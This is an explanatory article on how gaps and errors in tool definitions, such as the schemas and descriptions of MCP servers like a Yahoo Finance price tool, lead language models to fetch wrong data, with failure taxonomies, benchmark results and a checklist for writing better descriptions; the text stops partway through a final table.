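# How errors in tool definitions make language models retrieve wrong data, and which fixes the evidence supports

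## How a language model requests data through a tool

Language models obtain external data through tool calling, also known as function calling. On its own, a model only produces text based on its training data and what its users and developers have given it, so it cannot look up yesterday's closing price of a share or the status of a customer's order. Developers therefore provide tools, which are functions or interfaces to other programs (APIs) that a program calls when the model outputs a request.

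A tool definition gives the model the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters. Parameters are named slots that the model fills with values, called arguments. The data or error message that comes back is the tool result. The model has little other information about the tool, so if a developer leaves out a parameter or describes it vaguely, the model has to guess. A wrong guess often returns data that looks correct.

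*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance. A team connects a popular Yahoo Finance tool to a leading model to answer questions about a portfolio. The assistant handles simple requests well, such as the last month of prices, and the team ships it. Days later, users start asking about particular times, such as around last March. Responses slow down, costs rise, and the logs show the model fetching several years of prices to answer a question about a few weeks.

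### From question to answer

Suppose that in early December 2026 a user asks this assistant how Apple's shares did last March. The application first has to give the model the tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the provider's software inserts them into the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. The definitions take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can use at one time, and OpenAI bills for them as input. An application with many tools can leave some definitions out until the model searches for them.

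The model then decides whether it needs a tool at all. If it does, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments, for example:

```json
{"ticker": "AAPL", "period": "2y"}
```

This request is only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application reads the request, runs the matching code and collects the output, except for a few built-in tools, such as web search, which Anthropic's own servers run. The request usually passes through a wrapper, a layer of code that translates the model's arguments into a call to the underlying API and may drop or change some of those arguments.

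Finally, the application sends the result back to the model, together with the tool definitions, the original question and the model's request. The model then either answers the user or requests another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

The model never receives the code behind the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as *t* = ⟨name, desc, schema, impl⟩, where impl is the code that does the work. The model has access only to *M* = ⟨name, desc, schema⟩. Given a question *q*, it selects the tool with the highest probability P(*t* | *q*, *M*). Since impl does not appear in that expression, the code cannot influence the choice. Two tools with identical code but different descriptions are therefore different tools to the model. If a developer changes the code but not the definition, the model cannot detect the change until the tool starts returning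 odd results.

OpenAI suggests checking whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model was given, which it calls the "intern test". If not, the questions that person would ask show what is missing from the definition.

### The parts of a definition

Developers write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the shape of data. A simplified definition for a share-price tool might look like this:

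```json
{
  "name": "get_historical_stock_prices",
  "description": "Get past daily share prices for one company.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticker": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Stock symbol, e.g. AAPL for Apple"
      },
      "period": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["1mo", "3mo", "6mo", "1y", "2y", "5y"],
        "description": "How far back to go, counting from today",
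        "default": "1mo"
      }
    },
    "required": ["ticker"]
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool, and the model repeats it in the request. The top-level `description` covers what the tool does and, if the developer wrote it carefully, when the model should use it. Each parameter can also have its own description. The `type` keyword sets the kind of value a parameter takes. JSON Schema (2020) defines six basic types (null, boolean, object, array, number and string) and adds "integer" for whole numbers. `enum` lists the permitted values, so "2y" is valid here but "two years" is not. `required` lists the parameters the model must fill, and the rest are optional.

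A validator, a program that compares arguments with the schema, can reject a call that breaks `type`, `enum` or `required`. It ignores descriptions, which are only text for the model to read. It also ignores `default`, which JSON Schema's *Annotations* classes with the descriptive keywords, so the tool's own code has to fill in missing values. According to JSON Schema's *object*, arguments that the schema doesn't mention are valid unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false.

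A constraint that exists only in the description therefore works only if the model reads, understands and acts on it. Hasan and colleagues describe tool descriptions as both a specification of the tool's behaviour and a prompt that steers the model. A sentence can serve one purpose well and the other badly.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Yahoo Finance tool reached the team through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers offer tools to AI applications. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An application sends a server the request `tools/list` to get the tool definitions,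 and sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments to run a tool. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires an input schema for every tool. A description and an output schema, which sets out the structure of the result, are optional.

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and Wang and colleagues count more than ten thousand public ones. A team that builds an assistant therefore often relies on tool definitions written by strangers, for code the team has never read.

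### What went wrong with the price tool

The original Yahoo Finance definition has a `period` parameter with values from one day to the maximum available. Its description includes the instruction "Either Use period parameter or use start and end", but the definition doesn't declare `start` or `end` as parameters or give a date format. Hasan and colleagues argue that because the definition didn't show the model how to request a bounded range, the model used `period` instead and often chose a range far wider than the question needed. They call this a specification problem rather than a fault in the model.

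That diagnosis looks right, but the problem probably goes deeper than the wording. Glama, a public registry of MCP servers, lists a Yahoo Finance tool with the same description. The schema on Glama's *get_historical_stock_prices* page contains only `ticker`, `period` and `interval`, none of which accepts a date. The tool's options match those of yfinance, an open-source library for Yahoo's price data, but yfinance's *PriceHistory class* documentation also lists `start` and `end`, which do accept dates. These two parameters disappeared somewhere between the library and the model, leaving only a stray reference to them.

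No model could have requested March alone with that schema, because a period given on its own counts back from the present. In early December, "6mo" reaches back only to June, and the shortest option that includes March is "ytd" (year to date), which returns about 230 trading days instead of the 22 the user wanted. A model that followed the description and sent a `start` date might not have done better. JSON Schema allows extra arguments by default, and a wrapper that doesn't use `start` might discard it.

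Hasan and colleagues' team solved the problem by switching to a fork, a modified copy of the server. Its definition drops `period` and declares `start_date` and `end_date`, both in the format yyyy-mm-dd. The model then began to send date-bounded requests that fetched only the window it needed. The authors present this as a motivating scenario and attach no measurements to it, so it explains how a definition can misdirect a model without showing how much a repair is worth. (Defects of some kind are common: they found at least one in 97.1% of the 856 tool descriptions they scanned.)

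In yfinance the start date is inclusive and the end date is exclusive, so a request that ends on "2023-01-01" returns prices up to 31 December 2022. This detail is still missing from the fork's definition. If the fork's code passes dates to yfinance unchanged, a model that requests data for 1 to 31 March 2026 will get 21 of the month's 22 trading days and miss 31 March, which has the month's closing price.

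A reader can also easily miss such faults. Glama, which publishes ratings of tool descriptions, gives the original description five out of five for its explanation of parameters, even though it notes under a different heading on the same page that `start` and `end` are not in the schema.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an explicit error that the model can read. Under MCP, a tool that cannot complete a request returns a result with the flag `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem, for instance that a date is in the past when it must be in the future. The model can then correct the argument and try again. MCP handles other problems, such as an unknown tool name, as protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes these as responses the model never sees, although the specification allows applications to pass them on. If the application does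 not pass an error on, the model cannot use it to correct the request.

In a silent failure, the call appears to succeed but the answer is wrong or incomplete. For example, if the model omits `period` when it calls the original price tool, the tool applies its default of one month and returns prices for November and early December. `isError` is false because the tool ran normally. The model could detect from the date in each row that March is missing, but nothing in the system requires this check. The wide `period` in Hasan and colleagues' example is a milder case, since the returned data included the March prices. They report slower, costlier and less relevant answers.

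A well-formed call can therefore still retrieve the wrong data. The arguments `{"ticker": "AAPL", "period": "1mo"}` fit the schema but retrieve the wrong month. Constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema, would not prevent this error. A test that counts valid calls would also miss it, but it would lower the task success rate, the share of whole tasks completed correctly.

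### Four points where retrieval can go wrong

The model first decides whether to call a tool and which one. Wang and colleagues distinguish two errors at this step. The model may call no tool although a suitable one exists, or it may call the wrong one. For example, when asked about Apple in March, it might answer from its training data, or it might call `get_stock_info` instead of the price tool on the same server. They attribute the missed call to descriptions that are not specific enough and the wrong call to descriptions that are too general or ambiguous.

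The model can also get the arguments wrong, even when every parameter is present and clearly named. It has to know today's date to fill in `start_date` for "last March". It has to choose between two listed classes of shares to fill in `ticker` for Alphabet, and a description whose only example is AAPL won't help it choose.

A program then executes the call, and the model may receive bad data even if its request was correct. The wrapper can discard an argument, or the underlying service can fail without reporting an error. By default, yfinance logs errors instead of raising exceptions, which would interrupt the program. A wrapper that keeps this default and doesn't check the result itself could return an empty table to the model as if it were a normal result.

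Last, the model has to interpret the data the tool returns. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists misread results among the consequences of weak tool definitions, along with wrong and skipped calls. The price tool's results could be misread too, because its description lists both "Close" and "Adj Close" without explaining the difference, and it has no output schema. By default, yfinance adjusts historical opening, high, low and closing prices for events such as share splits. If the wrapper keeps that default, the number labelled "Close" may not be the price at which Apple's shares actually closed that day, and the model cannot tell this from the definition.

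## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A developer usually first learns of a retrieval fault from a wrong answer. For example, a user of the share-price assistant asks how Apple did in March, reads figures from November and complains. To find the cause, the developer needs the call record, an ordered log of the tool definitions, the user's messages, each request the model wrote, each tool result and the final answer. The log should include the definitions because developers change them, and the version in use at the time may explain the error.

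An error often becomes visible some steps after it began. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives the example of wrong arguments that follow from a wrong choice of tool. The model fills in arguments for the tool it picked, and a developer who notices only the odd arguments may rewrite parameter descriptions that were correct.

### Reading a call record

The developer should first make sure that the expected answer is right and that the service works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent, because an error in measurement can otherwise pass for an error by the model. The simplest check is to run the tool by hand with arguments known to be good. If that fails too, the fault is in the API or the wrapper. If it works, the developer can go backwards from the answer:

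1. Compare the answer with the tool result. If the result contains the right data and the answer doesn't match it, the model misread the result.
2. If the result is wrong, check the call that produced it. Zheng and colleagues' scoring program uses a fixed order: is there a call at all, is it well formed, does the tool exist, is it the right tool, are the required arguments present, and are the values right? Start with the earliest check that fails.
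3. Trace every argument to a source. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accepts values that come from the user, an earlier tool result, a stated policy, simple arithmetic or a standard mapping. Only a value with no such source counts as fabricated.
4. If a wrong value came from an earlier result, go back to the call that returned it and repeat step 2 there.
5. If a value has no source, the user probably left it out. The fault is then in the request, and also in the model if it could have asked and guessed instead.
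6. If the user supplied the value and the model dropped or changed it, apply OpenAI's intern test. If a person with only the definition and the request can't write the right argument, the definition is at fault. If they can, the model is.

The call `{"ticker": "AAPL"}` returned the last month of prices when the user wanted March. The model's answer agrees with the result, so the model didn't misread anything. It chose the right tool and filled the one required parameter, and "AAPL" is the standard ticker for "Apple". But no argument includes "March", which the user supplied. A person would fail the intern test here too, since the schema can't express March alone, so the definition is mostly at fault. The model is partly at fault because it left `period` at its default when "ytd" would have included March.

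A diagnosis like this is a hypothesis until a rerun confirms it. The developer changes one thing (the definition, the request or an earlier result), repeats the case several times, and checks whether the failure goes away. Zheng and colleagues tried a version of this on 98 failures, working out whether a correct output at the diagnosed stage would have rescued the task. It would have rescued 71, including all 48 with a single fault and 23 of the 28 in which one error had led to others. It would not have rescued any of the 22 with several independent faults.

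They also tried two real fixes on GPT-5.4 mini, with 30 tasks each. Where the tools had disguised names, adding plain aliases raised the number of successes from 21 to 30. Where the user's request was unclear, they told the model to reason step by step about its arguments, and successes stayed at 21. They had traced those failures to the choice of tool, so better reasoning about arguments would not fix them. Thirty tasks is a small sample, but the second trial shows how a team can spend time on a fix that doesn't address the cause.

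Reading records by hand is slow. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs, which took 20 to 24 minutes each. Another model can suggest where to look, but models are poor at finding the exact step, so a person still has to check it. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro located errors with 36% accuracy in one set of general-assistant records and 6% in a set of long coding records. Their method, which gives the model a map of which errors tend to cause which, raised accuracy to 17% on the coding records but lowered it to 30% on the general-assistant records.

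### Five ways to get an argument wrong

When a wrong answer is traced to an argument in a tool call, it helps to know what kind of error the argument contains. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies five kinds, based on the call records of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools. Three annotators revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly.

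In a missing-information error, the model leaves out something the task needs. In one case, a user asked for the likely gender of someone named Alex from the United States. The model sent the name but not the country, and the tool returned "male" with a probability of 0.95, which the model gave as its answer. The record shows no error because the country is optional, whereas omitting a required parameter makes the call fail with an error.

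Redundant information is a restriction that the user never requested. For example, a project manager wanted ideas for jobs in the tech industry, and the model limited the search to the United States. Such a restriction rarely raises an error. The search returns fewer results, but they look normal, so a developer will only find the fault by comparing the arguments with the request.

A model may invent a parameter name that the tool doesn't have. When asked for page 5 of a message board, one model sent `page_size`, and the tool rejected it as an "unexpected keyword argument". The model then tried page 5 on a different tool, which lists the boards, and eventually gave up. If a wrapper discards names it doesn't recognise, as might happen with the price tool's stray `start`, the same mistake produces no error.

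In a task deviation, the value is wrong for the task, such as the wrong region, date or ID. A typical case is `"period": "1mo"` for a question about March. Xiong and colleagues give a less typical example, in which a user wanted the first three papers on dark matter and the model added a list of IDs, "0,1,2,3". The tool rejected the format, and the model sent the same list again. That call could also count as redundant information or as a specification mismatch. More than half of the failed cases in their experiment likewise fitted several categories.

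A specification mismatch is an argument that breaks the tool's rules on type, range or format, such as "Australia" where a tool takes only an abbreviation. When a user wanted worldwide search trends for Bitcoin, the model tried "world", "COUNTRY" and "US" as the region, and the tool rejected all three. One error message pointed to a different parameter, `data_type`, which the model never set. Developers still report such mismatches. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of the CrewAI framework whose agent passed a dictionary (a set of named values) to a tool that takes a string.

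Validators miss some format errors. *SPRING-5* (2026) gives the example of the order-lookup tool in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where order numbers begin with "#". An order number is a string with or without the symbol, so a schema that sets only the type accepts both. The tool's description includes a warning about the symbol, without which the model would have to guess the format.

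### Which damage leads to which failure

Xiong and colleagues then deliberately damaged the inputs to see which failures followed. They collected 600 call records for each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. The requests came from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, with some extra ones written by GPT-4. They applied 15 kinds of damage to each set, for 9,000 runs per model, and compared the new arguments with those in the original records, which they treated as correct.

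The authors damaged the tool document in six ways: they removed the descriptions of required parameters, removed the examples, substituted descriptions from unrelated tools, changed the data types, swapped two parameters' descriptions, or reordered the parameters. They damaged the user's query in four ways: they removed the first detail, removed the last detail, replaced details with roundabout phrases, or added distracting text. The other five kinds of damage were to tool results: they replaced field names with labels such as "Object_1", added a prefix to IDs, rewrote field names in camel case (`closePrice`), rewrote them with underscores (`close_price`), or broke the JSON format.

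Wrong types in tool definitions had the clearest effect. They raised specification mismatch to between 20.5% and 24% in all four models, while under other kinds of damage it mostly stayed below 4% and never passed 7.3%. This is partly by construction, since a model that follows a false type will send a value of that type. Still, a value of the wrong type in a record gives a developer reason to check the definition first, because the model may have followed it faithfully.

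Removing descriptions made models omit arguments more often. ToolLLaMA left out needed information in 22% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 15%, compared with 0.8% and 5.2% when field names were changed to camel case, which should hardly matter.

Removing a detail from the query caused task deviation in 42% to 59% of runs. The models mostly made up a value and carried on. A few removals did no harm, for example because the detail was redundant, like the "ja" in "Japanese language (ja)", or because the model called another tool to look it up. But these were single-turn conversations, so no user could answer a question, and often no model could have recovered the reference value. The figure is therefore good evidence that a missing detail leads to a wrong argument, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would have asked for it.

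The milder results need more caution. The paper reports no second run on undamaged input, so it is hard to tell how often a model would have departed from its own reference anyway. Models vary from run to run, and a sensible new search phrase could count as a deviation. The camel-case condition gives a rough idea of this background. These are the shares of runs with task deviation:

| Model | Camel-case field names | Descriptions removed | Wrong descriptions | Wrong types | Detail removed from query |
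|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.0% | 19.0% | 27.8% | 46.0% | 58.2–58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.2% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 49.0% | 50.5–51.3% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 6.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 14.2% | 41.7–44.3% |

For both GPT models, removing the descriptions caused no more task deviation than changing the field names to camel case, so most of that 16% to 19% is probably noise. The camel case change is the closest thing the experiment has to a control, though it is imperfect because a change to a tool result can only affect later calls. After subtracting the deviation under camel case, a missing detail still adds 30 to 55 percentage points in every model. Wrong types add 27 to 37 points in three models and only 7 in Qwen.

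In all four rows, a wrong description caused more task deviation than no description, by 4 to 10 points. A developer who isn't sure what a parameter does would probably do less harm by leaving the description blank than by guessing.

The rate of invented names changed little with any of the damage, staying between 0% and 3.7%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that invented names come mainly from the models' own limitations. The experiment can't really support that conclusion, because none of the 15 kinds of damage renamed a parameter or removed one from the schema while the description still mentioned it. The original price tool had this fault, which is the one most likely to make a model invent a name.

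### The same errors in business software

Evidence from commercial software also counts against that conclusion. Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tested 88 operations from three business applications in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*: a help desk, a company database and a sales platform. REST is a common style of web interface, but few REST interfaces were designed for language models. Some of the tested operations took more than 15 parameters.

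A team can copy this method. The authors generated 747 test cases (the paper rounds this to 750) and sent each directly to the API to get the correct outcome. They then had a language model turn each test into a request in ordinary English. They gave an agent the request, the right tool and similar tools from the same application, and compared its calls with the direct ones.

They sorted the errors into four groups. In invocation errors, the agent chooses the wrong tool or repeats calls endlessly, often after an unhelpful message such as "Bad request". Input errors are missing or invented parameters, wrong types and wrong values. Output errors occur when the agent can't parse a result or the result is too long for the model. Execution errors are refused access and server failures.

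Input errors were the most common. On the 629 cases with accurate English requests, Mistral Large sent a wrong type in 20% of cases and a wrong value in 18%, compared with 45% and 44% for Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral and Llama chose the wrong tool in only 3% and 1% of cases, respectively. Only 53% of Mistral's cases and 35% of Llama's had no errors. In one example, the correct arguments were `per_page: 100`, `sort_by: "Priority"` and `sort_direction: "DESC"`, but the model sent "100" as text, "priority" in lower case and "DESC order".

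Some of these errors may be harmless. The authors count "John Doe" as a wrong value where the request had "john doe", but many systems would treat the two the same. A developer who uses this method should check whether a mismatch changes the returned data before trying to fix it.

The wording of the test requests also mattered. When a request read like a list of parameters (rated 2 out of 5 for naturalness), 92% of cases had no errors, compared with 65% when it read like something a person would write (rated 5). A team that tests its tools with stilted requests will miss faults that its users run into.

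The authors also added one sample input to each help-desk tool's description and reran 134 cases with Mistral Large. The share of cases without errors rose from 11% to 76%. Cases with wrong types fell from 50% to 10%, and cases with invented names fell from 21% to 1%. How often a model invents names can therefore depend heavily on the tool's definition. The size of the gain is less certain, because the authors produced the sample inputs with the same technique as the tests. A developer's sample might resemble the right answers less closely and help less.

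### What has changed in newer models

Before either study, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) catalogued these errors in *SpecTool*, a benchmark later renamed ToolScan. They used 150 queries to test 12 models for seven error patterns: too few calls, repeated calls, invented tool names, badly formatted output, and wrong argument names, types and values. GPT-4, for instance, wrote `releasestart` where a film database had `startyear`. GPT-4 still performed best, completing 71% of the queries, while Llama 3 8B completed 27%.

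Models have since become much better at forming a single call. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that leading models now handle single calls well. The remaining weaknesses are in conversations with several turns, in tasks where the model has to keep track of changes, and in knowing when not to call a tool. It is a narrative review and its authors didn't recheck the figures they cite, but newer tests point the same way:

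- Wrong types made up only 1% to 1.5% of the errors of two Gemini models in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), and wrong values 10% to 12%.
- In the hardest tasks of *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which chain many tools together, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted a required parameter 0.3 times per task on average and GPT-5.4 did so 1.1 times. MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times, so the choice of model still matters.

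Barke and colleagues looked for the failure from which each run never recovered. Malformed calls accounted for none of these failures in three of their four sources and 2% in the fourth. Such calls could still be common, because they usually produce an error message and the model can try again. Misread tool results accounted for 21% to 34% of the failures, depending on the source. Incomplete requests accounted for 33% in τ-bench, where the agent ran on GPT-4o, and 19% in a system that handles faults in cloud services.

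Details missing from a user's request still do the most harm in recent models, but only on some kinds of work. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the damage experiment on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It also ran every task undamaged, which Xiong and colleagues had not reported doing. When a detail had been removed, a simulated user would supply it if the model asked. All ten models did worse on damaged tasks. On Toolathlon, a set of tasks in everyday software, a detail missing from the user's request did far more harm than any of the other 11 kinds of damage. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, errors in written procedures did slightly more harm than any other kind.

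Part of the reason is that models still often guess when they should ask. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested seven recent models on 107 pairs of cases built around a value missing from the user's request. The models chose correctly between acting and holding back 70% to 82% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 82%.

Xu and colleagues also studied false tool descriptions, in one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description to make it false lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points (a net loss of four tasks out of 19), while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by about 5 (one out of 23 and one out of 19). They suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and raises no error. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on very few tasks.

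The paper examines all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a damaged task after succeeding on the undamaged version. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, it took a corrupted value and used it in its later reasoning. A developer who searches the log for expressions of doubt will therefore miss most such faults, and has to compare the values themselves.

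### From symptom to first check

The table below builds on Bandlamudi and colleagues' list of errors and suggested fixes. It lists the most likely causes, which a rerun should confirm before anyone rewrites a definition.

| Symptom in the call record | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes no call although a suitable tool exists | The description is too narrow or vague | Look in the description for the kind of request the user made |
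| The model calls the wrong tool | Two descriptions overlap, or a name is obscure | Read the two descriptions side by side, then add a plain alias and rerun |
| An error reports a missing argument | The definition doesn't explain the parameter, or the user left the value out | Search the request and earlier results for the value |
| The result is plausible but too broad, or covers the wrong period | The model omitted an optional argument and a default applied | Match each condition in the request to an argument |
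| The result is plausible but too narrow | The model added a restriction | Remove any argument the user didn't ask for and rerun the call |
| The model uses a parameter name that the tool lacks | The schema lacks a parameter that the description mentions, or the real name is unintuitive | Compare the description with the schema |
| The value is valid but wrong for the task | The request was incomplete, or an earlier result was wrong | Trace the value to its source |
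| The tool rejects a type, format or value | The definition has a wrong type or omits a rule | Compare the definition with a call that works |
| The model repeats the same call | The error message doesn't explain what to change | Read the message without the API's documentation |
| The result is right and the answer is wrong | The model misread the result | Recompute the answer from the result |
| A correct call fails when run by hand | The API or the wrapper is at fault | Log the request that the wrapper sends |

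## Finding and filling gaps in a tool definition

If a rerun points to the definition, the developer next has to find what it gets wrong or leaves out. Two surveys of MCP tools suggest which faults are common. One scored the text of each description and the other compared descriptions with the tools' code, so they found different kinds of faults.

### Two surveys of MCP tools

Hasan and colleagues took their 856 tools from 103 servers that earlier studies had used. They used Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources of advice to identify six qualities of a good description: a clear purpose, guidelines on when and how to use the tool, stated limitations, explained parameters, sufficient length, and examples that support the explanation instead of replacing it. Three small language models rated each quality from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect. For instance, an Airbnb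 search tool's purpose was counted as defective because its scores of 3, 2 and 3 averaged about 2.7.

All but 25 of the 856 tools (97.1%) had at least one defect. Parameters were opaque in 84.3% of tools, and the purpose was unclear in 56%. Servers run by companies did no better than those run by volunteers. For example, the entire description of one official PayPal tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

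The scoring instructions are strict. They give the lowest mark for parameters when the explanation is "only provided in schema form", so they could fail a tool whose schema describes every parameter well, even though the model would read those descriptions too. They also give the lowest mark for length to any single phrase, which may be all a very simple tool needs. The 97.1% is therefore the share of descriptions that fall short on at least one criterion, and the share that would mislead a model is probably much lower.

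Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and extracted each tool's description together with its code. GPT-4o mini listed the problems in each pair and grouped similar ones into 18 categories. In 3,449 cases the definition gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it didn't describe the returned values. These counts are rough, because one small model made the comparisons and the paper sometimes counts servers and sometimes tools.

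Such figures depend heavily on the standard used. Wang and colleagues found only 1,285 cases of a parameter without a description, equal to about 12% of the servers, far below Hasan and colleagues' 84.3%. Most parameters probably have some description, but not one that explains how the parameter affects the result.

Repeated tool names were the most common problem in Wang and colleagues' data, with 7,894 cases. *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports far fewer. Microsoft's researchers launched 1,470 servers with about 12,600 tools and found that 775 tools shared a name with another. The most common shared name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. A shared name matters only when one application loads both tools. Some applications, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, then add a prefix to tell them apart, while OpenAI's software kit for agents raises an error.

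### A checklist

The table below merges the two sets of criteria and adds one check, the fifth, which would have caught the stray `start` and `end` in the share-price tool. A dash means the survey didn't count that fault separately.

| Check | Tools that failed (Hasan and colleagues) | Cases of the fault (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Each parameter means in the code what the definition says it means | – | 3,449 |
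| Each declared type is one the code accepts | – | 203 |
| The tool does everything the description promises | – | 572 |
| The description covers everything the tool does, including side effects such as changing a record | – | 931 undeclared actions, 773 missing side effects |
| The description and the schema mention the same parameters | – | – |
| The description states plainly what the tool does | 56.0% | 3,572 |
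| It says when to use this tool and when to use another | 89.3% | 2,972 with no conditions, 1,583 with confusing ones |
| Each parameter has a meaning, a format, a default and a stated effect | 84.3% | 1,285 with no description |
| The definition describes the returned values | – | 3,093 |
| It states the tool's limits, including data it can't return | 89.8% | 1,137 |
| No other tool in the application has the same name | – | 7,894 |
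| Every sentence could change what the model does | – | 2,904 with irrelevant detail |

It makes sense to start with the checks for false statements, because in Xiong and colleagues' damage experiment a wrong description caused more deviation than no description. These checks require the code or, if the team doesn't have it, some trial calls. Scoring the text alone isn't enough, because a fluent description of the wrong behaviour could get full marks.

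### Finding out what to write

A developer who knows the tool can often fill the gaps from memory. The two groups that tested enrichment used different methods to find the missing facts for unfamiliar tools or for hundreds of tools at once.

Hasan and colleagues ran the tools to find gaps in their definitions. First, GPT-4.1 mini drafted a fuller description of each tool from the existing one and the schema. The researchers then wrote at least two requests per tool, one that should succeed and one that should return nothing or an error, plus one to three more for unusual cases. For the share-price tool, they asked for the prices of Salesforce shares over a month, then for a single day, then over two years. The single-day request returned nothing because the tool needs a range longer than zero days, which its definition didn't mention. The model then used the logs of these calls to write the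 final description.

Another method works from the API's formal specification. *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes ACE, an IBM system in which a language model infers missing descriptions from details such as the operation's name, its web address, its parameters and their permitted values. The model then writes sample arguments. ACE saves work by making no trial calls, but this leaves the model's inferences untested against the tool.

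One of the paper's own examples contains this kind of mistake. The tool deletes a resource limit in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to the enriched description, a caller can set `propagationPolicy` or `orphanDependents`, but not both. The sample input below it sets both. An ordinary schema check would accept the sample because each value has the right type, but a model that copied it would break the tool's rule.

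Whichever method a team uses, someone should compare the finished text with real calls. For the version of the price tool that accepts dates, a short description might read:

```text
Get past share prices for one company between two dates.
Use this for any question about a past period. For company details,
use get_stock_info.
The results leave out end_date: to include 31 March, send 1 April.
If both dates are the same, the result is empty.
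Returns one row per trading day by default, with none for weekends
or market holidays.
```

This covers the purpose, guidelines, two limits and the shape of the result in about 60 words. The date formats and each parameter's meaning can go in the schema, next to the parameters.

### Did fuller descriptions help models finish tasks?

Hasan and colleagues tested their new descriptions on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, web search and finding locations. Each task has 3.3 automatic checks on average, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them. The new descriptions raised the success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points across four models.

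| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after | Source of the "before" figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 | Earlier study |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 | Earlier study |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 | Earlier study |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 | Same study |

The last column matters because the authors did not run the baseline for three of the models. Because a full run of the benchmark costs between $75 and $600 per model, they copied those baselines from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe. For these models, the measured effect of the descriptions also includes any difference between the two set-ups and ordinary variation between runs. One known difference is in web search, where the authors replaced the original search server because its free allowance of 250 queries a month was too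 small.

Qwen3-Next is the only model the study tested with both the old and new descriptions. It completed 49 tasks with the new descriptions and 36 with the old ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.02). But Qwen3-Next has a short context, so its new descriptions included only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. The study's best-controlled result therefore comes from partially enriched descriptions.

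The 67% median rise in steps is also uncertain, because it comes entirely from the three models with copied baselines. Qwen3-Next took 26% fewer steps on average, although the paper also reports that about 74% of its tasks took more steps than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with that average. If the rise in the other models is real, some of the extra steps were useful, since the models passed more of the individual checks even on tasks they didn't finish. A team that pays by the token should still set a step limit before it deploys longer descriptions.

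Success fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and area (16.67%). The percentages imply that three of the four lost a single task each. The fourth, GLM-4.5 in web search on the replacement search server, went from completing 15 of 55 tasks to completing 10. None of the four involved Qwen3-Next. The 16.67% does not measure the risk that a better description will do harm.

The evidence for enrichment is strongest in finance, where all four models improved by 15 to 32.5 points. Qwen3-Next's score rose from 20 of the 40 tasks to 26.

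### Which parts of the description mattered

Hasan and colleagues then removed parts of the new descriptions in five combinations of model and area. They chose three where full enrichment had helped and two where success had fallen. They kept the schema in every test. The first row of the table comes from the earlier study, and the number of tasks is in brackets.

| Parts included | Finance, GPT-4.1 (40) | Locations, GPT-4.1 (45) | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder (33) | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder (19) | Web search, GLM-4.5 (55) |
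|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Everything | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Everything except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
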